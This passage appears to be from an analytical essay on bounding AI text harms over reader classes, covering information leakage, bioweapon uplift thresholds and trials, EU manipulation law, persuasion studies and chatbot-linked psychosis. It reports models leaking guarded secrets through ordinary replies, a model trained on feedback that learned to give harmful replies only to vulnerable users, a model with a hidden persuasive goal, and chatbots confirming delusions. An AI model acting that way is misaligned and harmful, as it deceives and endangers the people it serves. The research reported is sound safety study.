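Suppose one patient in ten tests positive, and the hospital encrypts the result with a short key. An observer with unlimited computing power can recover the key, so for that observer the ciphertext contains all the information about the result, about 0.47 bits. For an observer who has only fast methods and no key, it contains almost none. Once someone decrypts it, the second observer can use all 0.47 bits, so processing can create usable information even though it can't create Shannon information.

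Later work has extended the idea in ways that suit readers. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what a source adds to a baseline that the observer already has, such as the leaflet in a patient's medicine box. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single cases, whose value is negative when the observer would have done better to ignore the input, as with a misleading text. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates the patterns that a limited observer can learn from data from the part that looks random to that observer. It mentions the game-playing system AlphaZero, which learned superhuman play from the rules alone. But the paper's measure deliberately ignores what the patterns are useful for, so it can't be used to distinguish a chemistry lesson from a recipe for poison.

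Xu and colleagues prove that researchers can estimate usable information from examples, which no one can say of a reader's private beliefs. However, the precision is limited. If every prediction gives the truth a probability of at least about 0.7%, then with 100,000 examples and 90% confidence, their formula has a margin of error of about 0.08, plus a term that grows with the complexity of V. Even without that term, the margin is bigger than the whole budget of 0.07 in the worked example. The estimate is also an average, so one burglar with a note would barely change it.

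In practice V is usually a class of machine-learning models. Nobody has written down the V of a human being.

### "Couldn't have worked it out"

*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) explains why even cryptographers struggle to state what people can't work out. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and many systems depend on nobody finding two files with the same fingerprint. Such pairs must exist because there are more files than fingerprints, so a short, fast program that prints one must exist too. Cryptographers therefore can't claim that no such program exists. They mean that nobody *knows* one, a claim that Rogaway says seems to lie outside mathematics.

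Limiting readers' computing power has the same problem. For any harmful answer, the limit still allows a possible reader with very modest abilities who already has the answer in mind, or who lacks only the one number in the paragraph.

Rogaway avoids the difficulty by stating theorems as explicit reductions, which give instructions for turning any way to break a certain protocol into a way to find two matching files. The method of attack can even be "having a brain in your head that does some task well", so this kind of theorem can cover people without defining what they know.

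A reduction for text would need a task as clearly defined as finding two files with the same hash, and no one has proposed such a task for readers of a paragraph about painkillers. For harder projects, evidence of readers' limits would have to come from measuring what real people can do.

### Secrets in ordinary answers

People who judge leakage by reading a text can badly underestimate it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused direct requests. The researchers then asked for ordinary things, such as a list of random-looking numbers, and trained a small model to guess the secret from the replies.

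With the most revealing prompts, the trained decoder recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, compared with the one in 10,000 expected from guessing. Two other models leaked nothing detectable about secrets of four or more digits, and text written for open-ended tasks leaked almost nothing about the numbers.

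Fairoze and colleagues think that the models leaked the secret by avoiding it. If someone lists many two-digit numbers but never says 47, an attentive listener can learn something from the omission. On Claude Opus 4.6, the most emphatic instructions to keep the secret produced the most leakage, while with casual wording the decoder did no better than chance. This matters for randomised response, which assumes that safe replies leak nothing. An empty string chosen by a coin flip outside the model leaks nothing, but a refusal or a change of subject that the model writes itself may leak something.

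They also tested personal facts, such as a health condition, that an assistant had stored about a user. A language model that looked for the fact in the text had an advantage of 0.058, meaning it flagged present facts 5.8 percentage points more often than absent ones. A decoder trained on the assistant's outputs had an advantage of 0.319. This test covered one user profile and 15 facts, so the exact figures may not carry over to other people.

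These experiments were possible because they concerned secrets in a model's context rather than dangerous knowledge. The researchers chose each secret, so they could check every guess, much as the referee does in the left-or-right game. Even so, two observers of the same assistant's texts got results that differed by a factor of more than five. To set t, a designer needs to know the largest leakage for any reader in the class, but can test only the readers and decoders that exist so far.

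## Can readers be limited by skill and resources?

Skill is a more promising limit on misusers than prior beliefs, because researchers can test what people manage to do in a laboratory but can't measure what a stranger believes. This is true at least for difficult projects such as making biological weapons, which takes equipment, practice and money that most people don't have.

AI companies already write limits of this kind into their safety policies. They describe a kind of person and a kind of harm, and promise stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help that kind of person cause that kind of harm.

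### Whom the policies describe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to obtain and use known types of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The second covers new weapons that could be at least as destructive as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes.

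OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) draws similar lines. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do the whole job with laboratory equipment and no human help. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, repeats both definitions. They may not last, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI thinks the *Preparedness Framework* no longer fits its models.

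Nevo, Karpur and colleagues described attackers in more detail in a report for the US research organisation RAND. They studied how to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The report defines five tiers of attacker by staff, time, budget and existing access. The lowest is roughly one capable person with several days and $1,000. The third is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and the highest is a thousand experts with years, $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. The report also estimates how feasible 38 kinds of attack are for different attackers, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company, Irregular.

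| Class | Limit on the attacker | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Basic technical training | No date given |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Millions of dollars and recent PhDs, but no world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Expert training, or no person at all | No date in the definition |
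| Nevo and colleagues | Staff, time, money and existing access | None, since the question is whether the theft succeeds |

RAND's tiers work like attacker classes in cryptography. A company picks a tier and tries to build defences that hold against every attacker up to that tier. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up about protecting the know-how behind AI models, calls its version of the scheme "conditional rather than prescriptive". It describes the security an organisation would probably need against a given attacker and leaves the choice of attacker to others.

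The company thresholds instead put the emphasis on the least skilled people whom a model could make dangerous. In an earlier version of its policy, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic reasoned that helping people with basic training could greatly increase the number able to do this sort of damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

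### Uplift as the counterpart of advantage

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other resources they already have. For a person A with a particular goal:

uplift(A) = P(A succeeds with the AI) − P(A succeeds without it)

Like a cryptographer's advantage, this measure subtracts what the attacker could have achieved anyway. Many studies instead report a ratio, which can sound more alarming. If someone's chance of success rises from one in a million to four in a million, the ratio is 4, but the difference is only three in a million.

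A cryptographer who bounds advantage can focus on the strongest attackers, because extra computing power never lowers the best advantage an attacker can reach. But uplift doesn't have to rise with a reader's skill. Suppose an AI system leaves a beginner's chance of success at 0, raises a trained technician's from 2% to 20%, and raises a leading specialist's from 60% to 65%. The specialist is the most dangerous, but the technician gets the most uplift, so a designer who tested only beginners and specialists would miss the largest effect.

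The baseline needs a fixed date. If a company compared each new model only with the previous one, and each made misuse 10% more likely to succeed, every release would look like a small step, but after ten releases misuse would be about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start. OpenAI's 2021 baseline avoids this problem, although experimenters can only approximate it, usually by giving the comparison group internet access but no chatbots.

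Neither company quantifies "significantly" or "meaningful". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High threshold because it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people fit the definition of a novice, that could mean a hundred potential attackers or a million.

### Two trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked separately, without a teacher, on five tasks that together model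 a workflow in virology. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, a ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with any effect from AI access cutting the completion rate by three quarters to more than doubling it.

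Other results favoured AI somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the data, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group's opinion of the models fell, while the internet group grew more confident that the models would have helped.

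A computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. In it, 57 novices worked on difficult biology questions and planning problems from eight test sets. Ten alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet, while the other 47 each worked under one condition. Answers with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four test sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet, but the novices had the advantage of ample time, while the experts had no more than half an hour per question.

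The two results are compatible because a model can answer an exam question but can't physically do laboratory work, and it was often wrong about the materials that one of the laboratory tasks required. Skill already looked like a poor way to limit readers in 2025 for harmful projects in which knowledge is the main obstacle. The laboratory trial suggests that practical work still excluded most novices from projects in which it is the obstacle.

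Two other trials are less informative. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared people who had ChatGPT and the internet with people who had only the internet, but the pilot was too small to give statistically significant results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a three-arm trial with 527 red teams acting as attackers and 67 expert judges. Uplift was below the study's threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological threats.

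### What a small average can hide

A bound over a reader class has to hold for its most dangerous member, but a trial estimates an average. Suppose one novice in a hundred would certainly fail without AI access and certainly succeed with it, while access made no difference to the rest. The average uplift would be one percentage point, or less than one person in a group of 77, which Hong and colleagues could not have detected. Yet among a million people with similar training, AI access would enable 10,000 more to finish the work.

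The sample is also unlikely to include very talented people. If one person in a thousand has an unusual gift for laboratory work, a group of 77 has about a 7% chance of including one. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the effect of AI on cell growing depended on reasoning ability, experience in biology or experience with AI, but such checks can pick up broad differences between groups, not one exceptional person.

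Their participants also came mostly from the lower end of the companies' classes. On a 30-point scale of experience in biology, 84% scored 10 or less. A microbiology graduate with a few years in a commercial laboratory could still count as someone with a basic technical background, but would start with much more experience than these participants. Experts are harder to recruit in large numbers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 trial by Anthropic with 30 experts, which found no significant uplift from Claude 3, a model now several generations old.

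The laboratory result is still useful because its upper limit of 2.62 on the effect for a typical task, though loose, makes a tenfold effect unlikely. But it applies to average novices who used mid-2025 models on their own.

### The reader changes after the test

A limit on skill describes a reader only at one moment, because novices learn. By the end of the eight weeks, more than half of the internet group had used websites and videos to learn to grow cells, with no help from AI. Someone planning an attack can spend a year practising.

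People also work together. If each person has a 5.2% chance of completing the core tasks, the chance that at least one of ten people working separately will complete them is about 41%. A team that shares what it learns and gives each task to whoever is best at it should do better. Anthropic's definition mentions groups, but the participants in the laboratory trial worked alone and could not message each other.

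A novice can also combine AI systems. Zhang and colleagues let participants consult several models and check one against another, as a real misuser would. A company that measures the uplift from its own model alone may miss the uplift that model adds when used with others. For example, two models could each give little uplift alone but more together if one plans well but refuses practical questions and the other answers those questions but plans badly.

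In the computer-based study, AI models working alone often did better than novices who used them. As models do more of the work themselves, the user's skill matters less. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes the company's first model to reach its Critical threshold for hacking. With the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Limiting the class of readers to people who can't hack then excludes hardly anyone who can use the model. Laboratory work still needs human hands or robots, so skill may remain a useful limit there for longer.

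Open-weight models make the boundary harder to enforce. Anyone can download one and run it privately, where no company can monitor the conversation or close the account. In late 2026 the best of them were some months behind the strongest closed models. If the lag is less than a year, a novice can now download a model at least as capable as the ones in both trials. A company that keeps novices away from its newest model may therefore delay them by some months, after which they can get similar help elsewhere.

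The same lag makes uplift depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a novice's chance of completing some harmful project is 1% with the tools of 2021, 5% with the best downloadable model, and 6% with a company's new model. The new model's uplift is five percentage points over the 2021 tools, which measures how much more dangerous novices have become since then. Its uplift over the downloadable model is one point, which is how much the company would lower the novice's chance by withholding its model.

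Anthropic's policy has moved towards the second way of thinking. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. In the current version, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now recommends that all leading developers show that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. This standard is relative, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it in every case.

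### The developers' reply

The companies could fairly answer that they never offered a proof. OpenAI describes its framework as a guide for identifying progress in capabilities and planning a response. Under its governance framework, the company makes "a holistic judgment" from all the available evidence and treats a one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot make guarantees" when attackers keep adapting.

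A threshold can trigger a useful precaution without being mathematically precise. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. Doubt then leads to more safeguards, which is the right way to err. But a rule for deciding when to add safeguards doesn't limit the harm that remains once they are in place.

The companies can also try to enforce the class instead of assuming that misusers lack skill. Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers, which are programs that look for dangerous requests and answers, but exempts some trusted users. In an October 2024 plan that it still publishes (Anthropic, 2026), the company proposed to vet partners for general trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. Further layers would analyse past conversations and look for new ways round the classifiers.

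Access checks partly restore the role of a key in encryption. But the people with the best reasons for an exemption are trained biologists, who are also the most able to misuse what they get. Vetting therefore has to establish that they are honest, which a degree does not show.

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked some users over work that could help develop biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* identifies them as scientists, while the first threshold describes novices. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) adds that the company put stronger limits on dual-use biology in its latest models. The case is evidence that monitoring can catch skilled users, but we can't tell from it how many others went unnoticed.

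Enforcement can also fail simply because the filters are not running, in which case nobody has to outwit them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 11 months in a system that contractors used. The lapse covered 133 million exchanges.

When the filters do run, they stop many honest people. Suppose one user in a million is a misuser, and a classifier flags 99% of misusers but also 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag about one misuser and a thousand honest people. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced one model's blocking of biology requests by about 85% because of false alarms. It kept its restrictions on dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology, so honest virologists are still restricted.

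### The class against the six tests

Limiting a class of readers by skill and resources works better than limiting it by beliefs, but the class still doesn't meet the standard of a good attacker class in cryptography.

1. **Does the designer state the class in advance?** Partly. Both companies publish their definitions, and Anthropic lists its changes. But key words have no numbers attached, and Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023. One of the changes in 2026 was to the threshold for new weapons. Revising a threshold is sensible when the threat becomes clearer, but it makes it harder to hold a company to an earlier claim.

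2. **Could someone refute it, and could outsiders check?** Also partly. An independent trial can refute the claim that a model gives the average novice little help, and anyone can read how Hong and colleagues ran theirs. The claim that no member of the class gets much help is far harder to test. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so researchers use harmless substitutes, and companies redact sensitive details from what they publish.

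3. **Have capable people attacked it in public?** They have attacked the filters more than the class. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its classifiers. In Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company acknowledged that it might one day face misusers more sophisticated than these methods could simulate, and it has since built an automated system to search for weaknesses. But a skilled misuser who finds a weakness has every reason to keep quiet.

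4. **Is the class stable over time?** No, and this is its worst failure. Participants acquired new skills within weeks, and the AI systems available to them improve within months. The most capable models in the two trials were out of date within about a year.

5. **Can the designer raise the margin at a reasonable cost?** Not in the way that a longer key does. Stricter filters and closer vetting make misuse harder, but honest biologists bear much of the cost. Physical obstacles, such as controls on specialised equipment, could add a margin without restricting what people may read, though an AI company can't impose them alone.

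6. **Is a repair available when the claim fails?** For future conversations, yes. A company can retrain a classifier or close an account much faster than the world can replace a cipher. It can't recall an answer that someone has saved, or a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

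## Can readers be limited by how easily text harms them?

Limits on skill and money restrict people who would misuse a text, but they don't protect readers whom the text itself may harm. To prove a text harmless, a designer has to assume something about readers' judgement, and the readers who don't fit that assumption are often the ones most at risk.

Courts and legislators have been choosing such assumptions for more than 150 years.

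### The most susceptible reader

In 1868 an English court had to decide whether an anti-Catholic pamphlet about the confessional was obscene. Lord Chief Justice Alexander Cockburn asked whether it might reach people "whose minds are open to such immoral influences" and tend to "deprave and corrupt" them. Middle Tennessee State University explains that this became known as the Hicklin test, after an official involved in the case.

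Under the Hicklin test, a book that could corrupt the most easily corrupted reader is kept from everyone. Cockburn defended the test by noting that anyone, young or old, could buy the pamphlet on street corners. The test is the nearest thing in law to a bound over worst-case readers, although it covers only one kind of harm.

Some American courts adopted the test, but the US Supreme Court rejected it in two cases in 1957. In *Butler v. Michigan*, the state had made it a crime to sell anyone a book that might corrupt the young, and had prosecuted Alfred Butler for selling one to an adult police officer. Michigan argued that the law protected children. Justice Felix Frankfurter replied that it limited adults to "reading only what is fit for children" (quoted in *Unprotected Categories*). Michigan had a separate law against selling such books to children, so the wider ban added little protection.

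In *Roth v. United States*, the Court rejected judging books by isolated passages and their effect on the most susceptible people, because that could ban serious writing about sex. Under the new test, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Roth v. US*, a work is judged by how its main theme, taken as a whole, would affect the average person, by the standards of the community. This protects the average adult's freedom to read but leaves susceptible adults exposed. In 1968 the Court allowed a stricter standard for sales to minors, which works because a shopkeeper can usually check a customer's age.

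### Average and vulnerable consumers

European Union law uses two kinds of reader. Under a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, the test for an advertisement is normally its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This protects people from claims that would mislead a fairly careful buyer, but not from claims that would mislead only credulous buyers. Legislators wanted one standard for the whole European market, and they wanted to let traders use the ordinary exaggerations of advertising.

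According to the directive's preamble, judges decide how the average consumer would typically react. The concept is not statistical, and they don't need a survey. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that even an average consumer may have cognitive biases.

Judges apply a different standard, that of the average member of a vulnerable group, if a trader could foresee that a practice would distort only that group's choices. The group must be clearly identifiable and vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. This standard protects many elderly people from sales pitches aimed at them, but it gives less protection to the most confused member of the group, or to someone whose weakness the trader could not have foreseen.

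The EU's AI Act regulates manipulation more directly. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list three elements of this ban: the technique, a material distortion of behaviour, and significant harm that results or is reasonably likely to result. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. EPR quotes the guidelines as aiming to prevent AI systems from exploiting the "cognitive and other limitations and weaknesses" of people with disabilities.

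Under both bans, it is enough that a system has the effect of distorting behaviour, even if the company did not mean to manipulate anyone, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and the Commission recommends judging each case in its context.

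The Act leaves some readers unprotected so that ordinary persuasion stays legal. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that a distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion" to be prohibited. Arthur Cox gives personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms and the user's preferences as an example of lawful persuasion. A person who is grieving or hasn't slept for a week may be easy to influence without belonging to any group in Article 5(1)(b). Article 5(1)(a) protects that person only if the system used a prohibited technique and the likely harm is significant.

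A court can apply such standards because it is usually judging a particular complaint about a particular text. A designer who wants a bound must know how much a text could influence readers before anyone reads it.

### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with an AI model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. On average, they finished 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimate an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

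Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had researched the topics in advance and could win up to £1,000. In a later experiment, an AI limited to messages as short and slow as a debater's did no better than coached debaters. Readers were poor at protecting themselves, since their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was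 almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

Harm usually comes from what people do, so changes in opinion are only part of what matters. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave 14,779 people the chance to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The conversations shifted opinions mainly among people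 who had not supported the cause, but increased signing mainly among people who already did.

A limit on how far text changes beliefs doesn't limit how far it changes behaviour. A conversation might leave someone's opinions about painkillers unchanged but still push them towards an overdose they were already considering.

The size of the effect also depends on what people are choosing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people each chose one of five books. Random choices would have given sponsored books a 20% share, but their share ranged from 22% to 61% across experimental conditions.

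*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Some discussed public policy, finance or health with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, while a control group read information cards. The researchers measured changes in belief and asked people to make commitments, including some with real money. Results differed between topics and between countries. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much it influenced people, so a designer can't bound a text's influence by counting its manipulative sentences.

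Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low because seriously harming volunteers would be unethical. For the same reason, nobody can run the experiment most needed to establish a bound on harm, in which a model would try as hard as it could to persuade people to hurt themselves.

### Readers in distress

Evidence about serious harm has to come from outside experiments. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. Some people are in both groups. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

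OpenAI measured these rates by looking for signs of distress in users' conversations, and it warns that small errors matter when the condition is rare. If its system wrongly flagged five healthy users in 10,000, about five in seven of its flags for psychosis or mania would be false alarms. The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT made worse, since some people in distress would use it whatever effect it had.

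In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About 0.076% had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a story of persecution. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion, so training models to win approval could make the problem worse.

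Hospital records describe people who became ill, but they miss many cases. For *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched patients' records for words such as "ChatGPT", and three raters read the notes. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they found 28 cases of psychosis linked to chatbot use among 215,712 mental health patients, or 0.013%. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. The search could not find patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots.

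In 64% of the 28 cases, the chatbot seemed to worsen symptoms the patient already had, and it rarely seemed to trigger new ones. Most of the cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for telling users what they wanted to hear.

The psychiatrist John Torous is more sceptical. In Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), he says news reports led him to expect a wave of patients who never came. This is compatible with the Vanderbilt figures, because 28 cases in about 40 months is fewer than one a month, even at a large medical centre.

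Screening readers by medical history might miss many vulnerable people, because 61% of the Vanderbilt patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were in their first psychotic episode. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness who began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis. Within eight weeks he believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed these beliefs. He was admitted to a psychiatric ward, and seven months after his discharge he was well and working full time.

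Østergaard thinks the case supports the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. One case can't show what would have happened without ChatGPT, since mania sometimes begins at that age anyway. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) notes that research had not yet ruled out that users' delusions would have developed similarly whatever the chatbot wrote. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

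*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses 391,000 messages from 19 users whose chats had gone badly wrong. About half the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested how current chatbots would continue the chat histories of 18 people who reported such spirals, and found that the chatbots still behave in ways associated with delusions. This is good evidence about the chatbots, but it doesn't show how readers would respond to the new replies.

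### What no harm among 3,000 readers proves

Suppose researchers show the painkiller paragraph to 3,000 randomly chosen readers and none of them comes to serious harm. If the true chance of harm is p, the probability of this result is:

(1 − p)^3000

If 3,000 people read a paragraph and none are harmed, researchers can be 95% confident that the risk per reader is below about 0.1%, because at that risk the chance of seeing no harm would be only about 5%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. When n people read the text and none are harmed, the upper limit on the risk is about 3/n. If a billion people read the paragraph, a risk of 0.1% would mean a million cases. To lower the limit to 1,000 cases, researchers would need three million readers, with none of them harmed.

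Cryptographers can state that an attacker has a one in 280 trillion chance of guessing a key because they can count the possible keys. The designer can't calculate the chance that a paragraph will harm a reader in the same way, because nobody can count all the possible reactions and work out what fraction are harmful. The designer has to count how many people are harmed instead, and there aren't enough people to establish a chance that small.

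The rule of three also requires a random sample of the eventual readers, and someone has to notice any harm. The persuasion experiments used adults who had signed up for online studies, and most of the experiments measured little beyond opinions and small choices. If researchers had followed all 76,977 people in the 2025 experiments and found no serious harm, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm would still be about 0.004%, or 39,000 cases among a billion similar readers.

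Many of the harms also happen without AI, so researchers need a comparison group. Suppose three people in 10,000 would have a first psychotic episode in a given year anyway, and heavy chatbot use doubled that number. A trial would need to follow almost 80,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to keep the comparison group away from chatbots, which would be hard now that more than a billion people use AI.

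Averages can hide a few extreme cases here, just as they can in trials with novices. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the AI's advantage in 49 subgroups and found it statistically significant in 45. But a trait that one person in a thousand has would appear in only about seven of their 6,923 participants, too few for any subgroup analysis to find a danger specific to them.

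### Text that adapts to its reader

A trial of a fixed paragraph doesn't show what happens when a system chooses its words for each reader. Suppose there are 100 paragraphs, each of which would seriously harm one reader in a thousand, and no reader would be harmed by more than one of them. Researchers who tested each paragraph separately would find a risk of 0.1%. A malicious system that knew which paragraph would harm which reader could harm one reader in ten.

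In symbols, where the average is over readers r:

maximum over t of average harm(t, r) ≤ average of [maximum over t of harm(t, r)]

Trials of fixed texts estimate the left side. The right side is the risk from a system that picks the worst text for each person. Here it can be up to 100 times as large as the left side, the same factor as for an AI that chooses from a fixed menu of 100 messages.

In 2020 Amir Dezfouli and colleagues showed in experiments that a machine can learn to steer people in this way. They trained a neural network to imitate how people make choices in a simple game, trained a second network, the adversary, to manipulate the first, and then tested the adversary on people. In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options that sometimes gave a reward. The adversary's goal was to get them to choose a particular option, but it had to give both options the same number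 of rewards overall. By timing the rewards according to each person's earlier choices, it got people to pick the target option about 70% of the time.

The adversary also arranged the order of symbols in a reaction test so that people made more mistakes, and steered how people invested money with a partner. These were artificial tasks without conversation, so the 70% figure doesn't transfer to AI text. But they show that an adversary can train against a model of people and then succeed against real people not encountered in training.

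Current evidence on adaptation in conversation is mixed. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving models personal information about their readers increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. Conversation had a larger effect and was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message from the same model, perhaps because the model could answer each person's objections.

A small average gain from personal information doesn't rule out a large effect on a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained a language model to earn positive feedback from simulated users in therapy-like conversations. Only 2% of the users would reward harmful replies. The model learned to recognise those users from clues in the conversation and gave them harmful replies, but behaved normally with everyone else. If real training had the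 same result, a test with a few hundred typical users could miss the harmful replies almost completely.

### A limit on each message

A designer could accept that readers differ and assume only that no single message changes anyone very much. Consider a particular harmful act, and write p₀ for the chance that a reader would commit it before the conversation. The limited-influence class contains readers for whom each message changes that chance by at most δ, whatever the message contains. After n messages:

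chance of the harmful act ≤ p₀ + n × δ

The proof adds up the largest possible changes. The bound would hold even against a manipulative AI that knew everything about the reader and adapted every word to them, because the assumption covers every message the AI could send. Unlike a relative guarantee, the bound wouldn't require the AI to stay close to some other source of text. If the designer also knew p₀, the bound would be an absolute guarantee.

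The class excludes the reader who commits the worst act on seeing one comma, since that reader's chance jumps from 0 to 1. But it also excludes many ordinary readers. If an AI tells a patient that twenty tablets is a normal dose and the patient trusts it, one message raises the chance of an overdose from almost nothing to near certainty. The burglar with the note about the safe is outside the class for a similar reason. In both cases a single piece of information causes the change, so the assumption is plausible only for gradual persuasion. A designer would have to check facts and doses by some other means.

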